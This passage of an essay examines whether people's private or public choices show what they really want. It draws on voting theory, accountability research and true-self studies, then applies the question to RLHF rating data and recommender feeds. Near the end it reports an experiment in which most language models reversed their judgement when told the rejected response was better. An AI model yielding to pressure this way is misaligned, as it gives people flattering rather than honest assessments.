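Unlike Norma, who wants to be given an outcome she would never choose, many savers in another of the 2025 surveys would resent being given one they would choose. Bernheim and colleagues asked Americans about raising the early-withdrawal penalty on retirement savings from 10 to 30 per cent to help them exercise self-control. If they could choose the higher penalty for themselves, 44.0 per cent said it would make them better off. If the government imposed it, only 19.3 per cent said so, and people expected to feel much more anger and irritation.

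Anyone who acts for Ines, whether a guardian, a financial adviser or an AI system, therefore needs to know both what she chooses when alone and how much she cares who decides. Copying her private choices is reasonable only if she cares little about who decides. That is probably true of the free fruit in Goldin's sandwich shop, but it is a much less safe assumption when a decision involves guilt, pride or control over her own life.

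Asking her first is usually respectful, but it makes her responsible again. If an AI system asks Norma whether it should keep all 10 euros for her, she will tell it to split them. If it keeps the money for her without asking, it may please Norma but infuriate someone who behaves just like her. The system could learn a little more from how she felt about earlier decisions that others made without consulting her. But it would need strong evidence before acting on a theory that she secretly wants the money, because it could use such a theory to overrule everything she says and does, and the friend would lose 5 euros even if the theory were right.

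## Whether private choice has more authority than public choice

Someone acting for Ines could know exactly what she does alone and what she does in front of the room, and still not know which choice to follow. More data won't settle this, because it is a question of ethics. An answer that seems right for Ines may also seem wrong for other people who switch, so it helps to compare three of them:

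- Vera lives under a dictatorship. She praises the government at staff meetings, but in an anonymous survey that she trusts, she says she wants it gone.
- Ines gives the 100 euros to the charity in front of the room and takes the cash when she is alone.
- Otto decides whom his company interviews. When his managers review his decisions, he treats applicants of all races alike. When nobody will check, he passes over black applicants for equally qualified white ones.

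Under the private-baseline rule, Vera wants the government gone, Ines wants the cash and Otto wants to discriminate. Most of us would readily accept this about Vera but hesitate about Ines. We might believe that Otto wants to discriminate and still refuse to help him. A choice can have authority as evidence of what someone wants or as something other people should act on, and Otto's private choice may have authority only as evidence.

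### Fear and false praise

The economist Timur Kuran calls what Vera does preference falsification. In his definitions, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, a person's public preference is the one they convey to others, and their private preference is the one they would express without social pressure. Preference falsification means selecting a public preference that differs from the private one.

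Ines and Otto are also falsifying by that definition, but the word fits them less well. Vera's praise is a false statement, as she would admit to a trusted friend. Ines gave money rather than making a statement, and the patients got their treatment. Otto's fair decisions were also real, and the applicants he chose got interviews.

Kuran's work shows why the private views of people like Vera matter. Suppose ten colleagues all want the government gone, but most will say so only if enough others already have. One will speak even if nobody else has, two need two others to have spoken, and the remaining seven need three, four and so on up to nine. Only the first person speaks. If one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she speaks, then the other does, and then everyone else follows. The number of public critics rises from one to ten although nobody has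 changed their mind about the government. Kuran used a model of this kind to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

The case for trusting Vera's private answer is that fear would make her praise any government, so we can't learn from her praise what she thinks of this one. The same reasoning applies less strongly to Ines, who might give to a charity she considered mediocre because the room would admire her for it. It doesn't work for Otto, because his managers' scrutiny and the prejudice that affects his decisions when he is alone are both unrelated to a particular applicant's merits. We therefore have to decide which influences are distortions before we can say that privacy removes one.

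Vera also risks prison, whereas nobody will punish Ines for taking the cash. If the secret police disbanded and Vera risked only her colleagues' contempt, she might keep up the praise, and we would probably still trust the survey over it. But her situation would then be much closer to Ines's, differing mainly in how harsh the disapproval was and whether each woman would rather have no audience.

### Mill's case against the secret ballot

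Elections are the best-known example of institutions protecting private choice. If nobody can check how Vera voted, nobody can punish her for it. As Manin points out in *Open Voting in General Elections*, nobody can safely buy her vote either. Under open voting, a candidate could offer a favour and then check that the voter had kept the bargain. Some theorists complain that secrecy makes voting a private matter, but Manin replies that voters can profit from their votes much more easily when voting is open.

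John Stuart Mill had once accepted the case for secret voting, but in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he argued that people should normally vote in public. He reasoned that a vote gives the voter power over other people. Nobody has a moral right to such power, so voters hold it in trust and must use it for the public good, as jurors must. The public is therefore entitled to see how they use it. Mill thought secret voting would lead voters to conclude that they may vote however they like.

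Mill wrote that many electors have "two sets of preferences", one on private grounds and one on public grounds, and that they would like to admit only to the second. He wanted the second set to decide elections because he thought it was better, but he didn't claim that a public vote shows what the voter really wants. He argued that people are keen to show others the best side of their character, and that they vote out of greed or spite more readily in secret. In one example, Parliament is considering whether married women should have a right to their own property, and Mill asks whether a man's wife and daughters aren't entitled to know how he votes.

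He also thought an audience could make people more independent. Someone who expects to defend an unpopular vote has to find good grounds for it first.

Mill made an exception for voters who depend on the powerful. He believed that the late Roman republic had needed the secret ballot, and that coercion by landlords and employers had been the main evil in English elections thirty years before he wrote. He opposed the secret ballot in 1861 because he thought the voter's own selfishness had since become the greater danger.

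Mill's reasoning gives a plausible answer in all three cases without assuming that either public or private choice reveals the real person. Vera depends on people who could ruin her, so she should be able to choose in secret. Otto has power over applicants and owes them a fair decision, so his managers should watch him. Ines is deciding what to do with her own money. Mill accepts that people needn't think only of the public benefit when they use their own house or investments, so his argument gives no reason to prefer her public choice.

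### Votes that reveal neither preference nor judgement

In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), Brennan and Pettit revived Mill's proposal but doubted his assumption that people vote for what they privately want when nobody is watching.

They imagine a voter who would be $12,000 better off if George Bush rather than Michael Dukakis became president. On generous assumptions, his vote has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, so voting for Bush is worth one dollar to him. If his friends admire people who care about the poor, being able to tell them sincerely that he voted for Dukakis could easily be worth more than that. So he may vote for Dukakis in a secret ballot even though he would choose Bush if the decision were his alone.

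This voter still has an audience because he expects to tell his friends. Brennan and Pettit add that people also care about how they see themselves as voters, and voting in secret doesn't prevent that. The problem is worst when a private choice has little effect. Ines alone decides where her 100 euros go, so her private choice is better evidence of what she wants than a secret vote would be.

Brennan and Pettit conclude that elections should aim to collect people's judgements about the common good rather than their preferences. They expect open voting to help because people want others to accept them. They argue that in a society with many different opinions, the surest way for people to win acceptance is to vote in a way they can defend to anyone. If someone objects that a policy will damage the country, a voter can't defend it by saying that it suits him. They propose a modest change in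 which supporters of each candidate might use a different booth, so that others in the polling station could see which one a voter entered.

One objection to public voting is that people would vote as their friends wanted. Brennan and Pettit reply that most people move in such varied circles that their acquaintances would notice if they did. This reply doesn't help Vera, whose colleagues must all praise the same government.

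Manin thinks it is too optimistic for democracies as well. If everyone could look up everyone else's vote, people would mostly look up their relatives, neighbours and colleagues rather than strangers. Voters would then answer to their social circle, and Manin sees no reason to think its members are less selfish or malicious than the voters themselves. Although Brennan and Pettit don't want a record of individual votes, the worry applies to their scheme too, since the people who see a voter choose a booth will often be neighbours.

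### Lever's defence of privacy

Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, rejects the idea that voters are trustees. We normally hold things in trust for people who can't act for themselves, but a voter's fellow citizens have votes of their own. Voters also have much less power than legislators, who make binding decisions for everyone. Lever therefore wants legislators to vote in public as a rule, while ordinary citizens may keep their votes secret.

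Mill feared that if voting were a right, nobody could blame a citizen for selling a vote. Lever answers that rights often come with duties. A right to vote doesn't make it acceptable to vote with reckless indifference to others, just as a right to free speech doesn't make it acceptable to deceive or demean people. But a duty to vote well doesn't give other citizens a right to inspect one's vote. Similarly, people may hold mistaken religious beliefs, but we don't think this entitles us to make them discuss their religion.

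Lever also objects that compulsory openness would expose voters to humiliation for mistakes that almost certainly made no difference to the result, and that it would favour confident, thick-skinned people with conventional opinions and discourage others from voting at all. Lever notes that Brennan and Pettit use the tiny effect of a single vote to argue that people won't vote their preferences, but never consider what it means for their own proposal. If one vote matters so little, a selfish one does little harm. This is a fair point about any one voter, but Mill was worried about the great deal of harm that many selfish votes can do together.

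Lever defends private voting without claiming that private votes are wiser or more sincere than public ones. A later article, *Privacy and Democracy*, builds on this defence and treats privacy as part of what makes a government democratic, as well as a means of protecting voters. If that is right, Vera is entitled to a secret ballot even if her public opinions are better than her private ones.

The same reasoning doesn't protect Otto's hiring decisions. Lever writes that a person's private belief in their own racial superiority is nobody else's business, as long as they don't promote racial hatred, deny people jobs or otherwise mistreat them. Otto is denying people jobs. Lever and Mill disagree about voters, but both would have reason to let Otto's managers see what he does.

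Vermeule (2015), in *Open-Secret Voting*, proposes that a group vote once openly and once in secret, and treat one vote as a second opinion on the other. A company board might find that nine of its ten members support a merger openly but only four do in secret. The board would then know that at least five members had views they were unwilling to defend or concerns they were afraid to raise. It could find out which before going ahead, without having to decide which vote was real.

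### Answering to an audience

The political theorist Jon Elster used the term "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" for the way having to speak in public can restrain people who remain just as selfish. A small-business owner who wants a tax cut won't persuade many people by saying so, and has to appeal to a principle, such as helping all small firms. If the principle matches the owner's interests too neatly, listeners will be suspicious, so the owner may have to accept a less profitable version. If the same principle becomes inconvenient next year, the owner can't abandon it without looking like an opportunist.

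Otto's managers could restrain him in this way. If he justifies rejecting a black applicant by pointing to a low test score, he will find it hard to explain why he interviewed a white applicant with the same score. Vera gives reasons in public too, but her listeners will accept only one conclusion, so she merely gets better at inventing arguments for it. Ines doesn't have to give reasons, because the people in the room ask only what she decided.

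Psychologists have tested when expecting to answer to others makes people think better. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the conditions under which accountability weakens biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. An experiment reported in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) tested a model with three predictions:

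- People who know what the audience thinks, and haven't yet committed themselves, will shift their views towards the audience's. This takes little effort.
- People who don't know what the audience thinks, and haven't committed themselves, will consider several sides of the question and criticise their own reasoning in advance.
- People who must answer for a position they have already taken will put most of their effort into defending it.

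A researcher quoted by Government Executive (2017) concluded from work in this field that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Vera and Ines both know what their audiences want. So did participants in the Bonn donation experiment, who announced their decisions to a committee that would rate their generosity. When people know what their audience wants, their public choices are weak evidence of their considered judgement, though they may show how much people care about the audience's opinion. Ines's public choice would deserve more weight if she had to explain it to people she respected, without knowing what they thought of charity.

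Accountability has had mixed effects on unfair treatment. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports that students favoured their own group less when they expected to justify how they divided hypothetical rewards. But *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that accountability did not significantly improve people's moral attitudes, whether they had to answer for their reasoning or for the outcome. Accountability can also make people less fair to outsiders. Groups tend to compete harder than individuals, and *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* reports an experiment in which accountability widened that gap.

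Self, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) used a task similar to Otto's in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*. Nearly 300 business students sorted 75 fictional applicants, black and white, male and female, by how much each deserved an interview. One group of students was anonymous. Another expected to tell an experimenter how they had reached their decisions, and to be checked for whether they had judged everyone consistently and fairly. A third group expected the experimenter to compare the share of women and minorities they chose with a target of 60 per cent.

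Students who expected to be asked about their procedure treated white men and equally qualified applicants from other groups about equally. Those who expected to be checked against the target preferred the other applicants to equally qualified white men in five of six comparisons. Self and colleagues also found that students with a target chose less qualified applicants, but the significant differences were at most 0.07 points on a seven-level scale, which seems too small to matter much to an employer.

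The task was a simulation, and most of the students were women, so we can't infer much from it about how often real employers discriminate. But it shows that Otto may not have a single public choice to compare with his private one. He might favour white applicants when nobody checks, treat everyone alike when his managers examine his reasons, and favour black applicants when they count his results. Even if public choice has more authority, we would still have to decide which of his two public choices to prefer.

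### Esteem as something worth wanting

An audience may also offer the social acceptance that people want. Brennan and Pettit quote the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that two dominant interests, economic gain and social acceptance, explain much of what people do. If he was right, a researcher who removes every effect of an audience leaves out one of the two main things people care about.

People can have good reasons to want esteem. It helps them earn others' trust and gives them some evidence that they are living well. Ines may value her colleagues' opinion because she knows she is a poor judge of her own character. Wanting to belong to a group whose members respect one another also seems no less reasonable than wanting 100 euros. If we ignored every desire that depends on what other people think, we would ignore much of what people want from friendship and love.

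If esteem is part of what Ines wants, her two choices don't conflict, and neither reflects her real preference more than the other. Someone acting for her could therefore give in her name at a public dinner and otherwise leave the money in her account.

The same policy works well for Vera. A colleague who drafts her remarks for a staff meeting should include the praise, because she would choose to include it and leaving it out could put her in prison. If the colleague could cast her vote in a secret referendum on the government, they should vote against the government. Her public choice is a good guide to what she wants to say in public but a poor one to how she wants her country governed.

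But some decisions don't clearly belong to either setting. If Ines leaves money in a will, people will learn what she decided, but she won't be there to enjoy their respect. We would have to know whether she wants people to think well of her after her death, and we can't learn that from either of her two choices. Matching also gives an unacceptable answer for Otto, because an assistant who followed it would discriminate on his behalf whenever nobody was checking.

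### Reflective endorsement

A different approach is to ask which of their own motives people approve of. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting to do something and wanting to be moved by that desire. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt thought that an addict who gives in acts on a desire that is, in an important sense, not their own.

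On this view, it doesn't matter in itself whether anyone is watching. Vera approves of her opposition to the government and thinks the government forced her to praise it. She may also approve of her caution without thinking it expresses her political opinions.

For Ines, the answer depends on which choice she endorses, and her choices alone don't show that. If she wishes she were more generous and is grateful that choosing in public helps her act as she thinks she should, she endorses her public choice. If she thinks she has every right to the money and resents the pressure to give it away, she endorses her private choice.

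Otto could also endorse either his public conduct or his prejudice. If he is ashamed of his prejudice and glad when his managers keep it in check, he endorses his public conduct. But if he is a convinced racist who behaves well only to keep his job, he endorses the discrimination. The prejudice would then be truly his by Frankfurt's test, which is a reason to hold him responsible for it but not to help him act on it.

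Another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire. If Ines wants to be moved by generosity, we can ask whether she wants to have that desire, and so on without end. It is also unclear why a higher-level desire should have more authority than a lower-level one. A common reply is that people endorse motives because of what they believe is valuable, not because they have another desire. This gives endorsement a better foundation, but Ines may judge what is valuable differently in company and alone, just as her regrets may differ, so a single answer wouldn't be enough.

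### Excluding preferences on moral grounds

Harsanyi thought that even a well-informed and carefully considered preference might deserve no weight. As a utilitarian, he believed that social decisions should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person doesn't require us to help them hurt another.

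Suppose 1,000 people would each gain happiness worth 1 euro if Otto's company hired no black staff, and one applicant would suffer a loss worth 500 euros. If we count every preference, the policy produces a net gain worth 500 euros, but if we exclude the 1,000 malicious preferences, only the applicant's loss remains. The result would be the same whether those people expressed their preferences publicly or only in private.

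Harsanyi's list may be too narrow to cover Otto. He may feel no malice towards anyone and discriminate because he thinks customers prefer white staff. His motive would then be profit, which isn't on the list. The list could also be too broad for Vera, whose opposition to the government may involve plenty of resentment. We would have to separate her wish to see officials suffer from her wish to live in a free country.

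The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". He distinguished between filtering the preferences that go into a decision and limiting its possible outcomes. A law against racial discrimination limits outcomes. It forbids what Otto does whether he acts from malice, for profit or out of habit, so nobody needs to know his private motives to apply it. Filtering preferences goes further, because the 1,000 people in the example would have no influence even on decisions the law left open.

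Goodin also suggested that people launder their own preferences in public decisions by putting forward only those they can defend to others. This is close to Mill's view of open voting, and it is a reason to pay attention to public choices. But the preferences people hold back are those their particular audience condemns, which may not be the ones that are wrong, as when Vera holds back her wish for free elections at work.

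Moral exclusion gives no reason to overrule Ines in either setting. She harms nobody by wanting 100 euros or wanting people to admire her, so she may act on either preference. Some people think she has a duty to save a life when it costs her so little. If they are right, she would have that duty even if she kept the cash in both settings.

Excluding preferences on moral grounds also changes the purpose of comparing public and private choices. The comparison was appealing partly because researchers could follow a procedure to find out what people value, without first deciding what they ought to value. Anyone who rejects Otto's private choice because discrimination is wrong gives up that neutrality. They may well be right to do so, and the comparison is still useful. The company learns from it that Otto behaves fairly only under review, which is a good reason to keep the reviews.

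### Moral opinions about the true self

Many people would still feel that either the public or the private choice is a person's real one. Psychologists have found that this feeling depends partly on moral approval. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) report that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. What they consider good depends on their own values.

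Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the studies with 803 Americans. In the first, each participant read about people changing in four good ways, such as overcoming alcoholism, and four bad ways, such as becoming a worse parent. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of the four good changes to the person's true self, compared with 2.1 of the four bad ones. The tendency is therefore real but far from absolute, and it reversed in a story about a boss, where more participants saw the true self in the change for the worse.

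The second study used changes that either liberals or conservatives would be more likely to approve of, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality or an unpatriotic person becoming patriotic. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far the person's true self had emerged.

| Participants | Average rating for changes that fit liberal values | Average rating for changes that fit conservative values |
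|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both groups read the same stories, but each was more inclined to see the true self in changes that fitted its own values.

Participants were also slightly more likely to see the true self in changes they thought followed social norms. We might have expected the opposite if they had thought of the true self as what remains without social pressure. But the correlations were mostly weak, and people may approve of many of the norms they live under.

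The tendency appears to be widespread. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports it in several cultures and even among misanthropes. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) uses it to explain why people's moral opinions also affect what they think another person values. An observer who says what Ines, Vera or Otto values may therefore be partly expressing approval while believing that they are only describing the person.

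Philosophers' intuitions may be no more neutral than the public's. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, discusses Pierpont, a man with homosexual desires that his church had taught him to reject. According to the philosopher Joshua Knobe, members of the public tend to think that Pierpont's desires reveal who he is. Most philosophers have instead located the self in the commitments a person endorses, in this case the church's teachings. Many people would therefore reject the answer that reflective endorsement gives, perhaps partly because they see nothing immoral in homosexuality.

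These studies asked about changes in a person's life, not about differences between public and private behaviour, so they don't show that our reactions to the three cases come from moral approval. We can check our reactions by reversing the moral content. Imagine that Vera lives in a democracy, praises free elections at work and privately longs for a dictator. Imagine that Otto has racist managers, turns black applicants away when the managers are watching, and interviews them when he is unobserved. Anyone who thinks that private choices reveal the real person should say so in these versions as readily as in the originals. Someone who finds Otto's private choice much more revealing in this version than in the original has been relying at least partly on a belief that discrimination is wrong.

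## Using the criterion on human data that train AI systems

Developers of AI systems pay people to judge AI responses, then train the systems on those judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a worker called a rater reads a prompt and two or more responses and picks the one they think is best. The developer uses many of these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then adjusts the AI system to produce responses that score highly.

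Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 55 of 100 raters pick response A, the formula fits best when A scores 0.20 higher than B. If only 40 pick A, it fits best when A scores 0.41 lower, and the system learns to avoid responses like A. An audience that changes 15 raters' choices can reverse what the system learns.

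Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that developers normally treat answers from different people, wordings and contexts as interchangeable, so that one answer per comparison is enough. This assumption is wrong if raters answer differently depending on who will see their choices.

### The raters' audience

Suppose a company hires Ines to rate AI responses, and she works alone at home. The company may still check her work and decide whether to keep her. The platform where she found the job may show her approval rating to future clients, and researchers may read her answers. She also knows what she chose, so her self-image can affect her ratings. Wu recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95 per cent, so they had good reason to care what their clients thought of them.

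The instructions for Community Alignment, a large dataset, were meant to reduce outside influence on raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues note that raters often have to follow an external rubric. If a rubric tells Ines to prefer polite responses, her choices show how well she follows it but little about what she likes. Zhang and colleagues instead asked for personal opinions and told raters, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." They also asked raters to ignore social media trends and news articles, to be honest, and to leave out anything that could identify them, so that the data would be anonymous.

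This anonymity protects raters from people who later download the dataset, but not from everyone involved in collecting it. The researchers worked with the hiring company to review individual raters and removed more than 350 for repeatedly failing quality or performance checks. In the main phase, raters had to explain 28 per cent of their choices in writing, and those who kept giving poor explanations lost the work, which paid between $28 and $90 an hour.

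The auditors graded the quality of the explanations, and a rater could pass with an unpopular opinion. But Ines might still pick whichever response was easier to defend. She might also think harder, as people sometimes do when they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. All the raters received the same instructions, so the dataset can't show which effect was stronger or whether raters stopped thinking about what the company wanted.

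The instructions also told raters that their input would help shape future AI content, which could change their answers for reasons unrelated to image. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI. According to WashU, the researchers' university, these players were consistently more likely to seek a fair share, even when it cost them money, and they kept doing so after hearing that the training had ended.

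An AI that learns from Ines's choice counts as an audience only if she thinks someone will judge her by that choice. But the training gives her choice more consequences, because refusing a stingy offer may teach the AI to make fairer ones. Similarly, a rater whose choices train an AI may pick the response she wants AI systems to give everyone, even if she would prefer the other one for herself.

No study seems to have randomly varied who raters think will see their judgements of AI responses. The ultimatum experiments come closest, but they varied whether an AI would learn from people's choices, not whether another person would see them. We therefore don't know how much an audience changes ratings. We also can't use estimates from experiments on generosity, because nobody has shown that approving a chatbot's response works like giving money away.

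### Consistent ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings don't reflect a preference at all. They looked in two public datasets for raters who had judged the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' replies, one rater gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" a score of 10 on one occasion, 50 on another and 100 on a third.

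Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same rater scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no opinion on the matter, and 14 as preferences the rater constructed on the spot. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could have a stable preference about a particular exchange.

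In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts contained the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then divided the PluriHarms raters by how consistently they scored prompts on the same theme. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They also simulated five raters judging each prompt, and report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flipped prompts with only the consistent half and 11 with only the inconsistent half. If the dataset contains 150 prompts, 18.6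 per cent is roughly the two counts combined, and removing inconsistent raters flipped only about 11 per cent.

Even the lower figure would matter for training a system to refuse harmful requests. But raters who do poorly on this measure of consistency aren't necessarily unreliable. The measure compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme with how much they vary across random prompts. Someone who gives every prompt about self-injury a score near 100 therefore looks more consistent than someone who gives high scores to requests for methods and low scores to requests for help avoiding them, although the second may have read more carefully. Removing such raters would make the verdicts stricter without bringing them closer to what people really think.

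Ghafouri and colleagues vary the time and wording in their tests, and they recommend varying the order too. None of these tests varies the audience, so someone who answers to look good could pass them all. Suppose Ines marks every crude joke as harmful because she thinks a reviewer would disapprove if she didn't. She would probably do the same next month, whatever the wording or order. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent even if the researchers meant something else.

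### Explaining a choice someone else made

Wu tested raters for choice blindness, the failure to notice when someone replaces the response they chose. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and justified half of their choices on a separate page. For four of those choices, the page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants detected only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

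One participant had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The justification page instead showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a rater prefers the response they are defending. Audits of written explanations, like those for Community Alignment, can catch raters who aren't reading, but they can't confirm a preference. The experiment doesn't show that people chose at random. They could see both responses when choosing but only one when explaining, and ordinary rating work doesn't involve swaps.

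Some participants may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. In total, 40 per cent showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine described it afterwards but had not objected during the task. Wu rejects the explanation that participants did what they thought the experimenter wanted. But people who need good approval ratings to find work have a reason not to tell a client that its page is wrong. Repeating the experiment with credible anonymity for half the participants would test whether this kept them quiet.

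Wu also tested how unreliable answers affect a reward model by randomly reversing some of the choices in 160,800 comparisons before training. Reversing 10 per cent reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16 per cent halved the average score gap between better and worse responses for a small model, while a larger model needed about 33 per cent for the same effect. But when Wu reversed the closest 30 per cent of comparisons, both models learned almost none of what they otherwise would have.

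An audience probably also influences close calls most, because raters with strong opinions have less reason to switch. This influence may be harder to detect than Wu's reversals. Random mistakes partly cancel out as the dataset grows, but if review makes raters more cautious, more data from reviewed raters will contain the same bias. Wu could measure the damage by testing the models on unaltered comparisons. A developer who tests a reward model on answers that raters gave to the same audience could see excellent accuracy even if the model had learned the bias, because the test answers would contain it too.

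Replacing the raters with AI wouldn't necessarily help. Wu asked language models to choose between responses, then told them that the rejected response was much better and that they should reconsider. Of the 13 models given this test in its proper form, the median model switched 91 per cent of the time. None of the 13 is among today's strongest models, so current systems may resist better, but developers would have to check.

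### A procedure for testing raters

A team could find out how much the audience affects its own data by taking these steps:

1. Randomly assign what raters hear about their audience. One version promises that nobody, including the company paying them, can connect their answers with them. The other says that a reviewer will read their answers under their names.
2. Give the same raters some of the same items under both versions, in random order, and repeat other items under the same version.
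3. Separate the constant raters from the switchers, using the repeats to estimate how many switches are just slips.
4. Choose a rule for the switchers, and record the reason for it, before seeing the results.
5. Report the verdict under every rule, including the ones the team didn't choose.

Both promises in the first step have to be true. An independent organisation could match each person's answers, pay everyone, and give the team only the totals. The question, pay, instructions and attention checks should be identical in both versions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes in a driving game with a fixed scoring system. Training people to judge the routes in a particular way changed the preferences they expressed, and rewording the question also changed them in some cases.

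Raters also shouldn't choose their own version, because those who volunteer for review by name may be unusually confident or have unusually conventional opinions. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) raises the same problem with asking people's consent to train AI on their behaviour, since those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. Each rater should see at least 15 to 20 items again. By their calculation, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Comparing two audiences would cost more, because the team needs repeats within each audience as well as between them. A long gap between sessions is also worth paying for, because it makes raters less likely to repeat a remembered answer.

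### One response, two verdicts

Suppose 100 raters see a chatbot's frank answer to a question about how to take a recreational drug more safely. They can accept the answer or say that the chatbot should have refused. When the raters are anonymous, 55 accept it. When a reviewer will see each rater's name and choice, 40 do. If review never makes anyone more accepting, 40 raters accept the answer in both cases, 45 reject it in both, and 15 accept it only when anonymous.

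| Answers used for training | Accept | Reject | Score of the answer compared with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 55 | 45 | 0.20 higher |
| Reviewed by name | 40 | 60 | 0.41 lower |
| Constant raters only | 40 | 45 | 0.12 lower |

The private-baseline rule trains the system to give the frank answer, while the public majority trains it to refuse. A narrow majority of the constant raters also rejects the answer. If the switchers' preferences are divided in the same proportions as the constant raters', about 7 of the 15 favour the answer, bringing the total to 47 of 100, which is still a rejection.

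The constant raters' majority verdict doesn't depend on the assumption that review pushes everyone the same way. If g people accept the answer in both settings, g + 5 reject it in both, so constant rejecters always outnumber constant accepters by five. But the number of constant raters could be anywhere from 5 to 85.

More generally, most constant raters accept a response only if the two totals for acceptance add up to more than 100. Training on constant raters therefore gives the same majority as pooling the anonymous and reviewed answers with equal weight. This amounts to deciding that public and private choices count equally, although it looks like a way to avoid deciding between them.

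Rating errors would make the groups harder to identify. If each rater gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, about 18 people will seem to switch from accepting to rejecting under review, and about 4 will seem to switch the other way. If raters answered the same question twice for the same audience, about 5 would seem to switch in each direction, so the team could reasonably attribute the 4 to error.

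How the team should treat the 15 real switchers depends on why they switch. They may worry that the reviewer will think they approve of drugs. Or they may read more carefully when someone will check their work, and notice that the answer gives a dangerous dose. The team could test the second explanation by adding responses with deliberate errors and comparing how many the raters catch in each setting. If reviewed raters catch more, their ratings deserve more weight on questions of accuracy. If they catch no more errors but reject frank answers more often, the anonymous ratings are probably better evidence of what raters think about frankness.

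Neither set of ratings shows what would be best for the person who asked about the drug, because the raters are choosing for someone else. A rater who rejects the answer might be glad to get it if she needed it herself.

The team should also say which people and which audience its figures describe. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who claims a system represents people's different preferences must specify whose judgements count as the standard. One aim they describe is for a system to give each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. In our example, the same 100 people provide two targets, 55 per cent and 40 per cent. Wu and Bodhwani also show that a system can match a whole population while getting every subgroup wrong. A total can also conceal audience effects, for example if review makes older raters stricter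 and younger ones more lenient.

### What people click on in private

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, have long learned from behaviour that is often private. Shares are public, but people who click on a post at home usually don't expect anyone to judge them for it. If private choices reveal what people really want, a feed that learned from clicks should suit its users well.

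Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested a feed of this general kind. In a preregistered audit, they compared Twitter's algorithm, which ranked posts by engagement such as clicks, shares and likes, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to opposing groups, and users said they did not prefer the political posts it selected.

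These answers had an audience too, since the users gave them to researchers. Some people may enjoy angry posts and not want to admit it, but their clicks don't show that they enjoy them either. People also click because a headline alarms them or because they want to know what their opponents are saying, and they may later wish they hadn't. Privacy doesn't remove these influences, and it may strengthen them if people resist temptation better in company.

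A private choice between whole feeds would be better evidence. Users could try each ranking for a week and then choose one for the next month, without anyone else learning which. They would know what each feed was like and wouldn't be reacting to a particular headline. If they still chose the angry feed, it would be much harder to say that they didn't want it.

An AI assistant that learns from private use has the same problem. If Ines asks it for gossip every night but says she would like to read more history, fewer people see her requests than hear about her ambition, but that alone doesn't make the requests a better guide to how it should help her.

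### Norms instead of preferences

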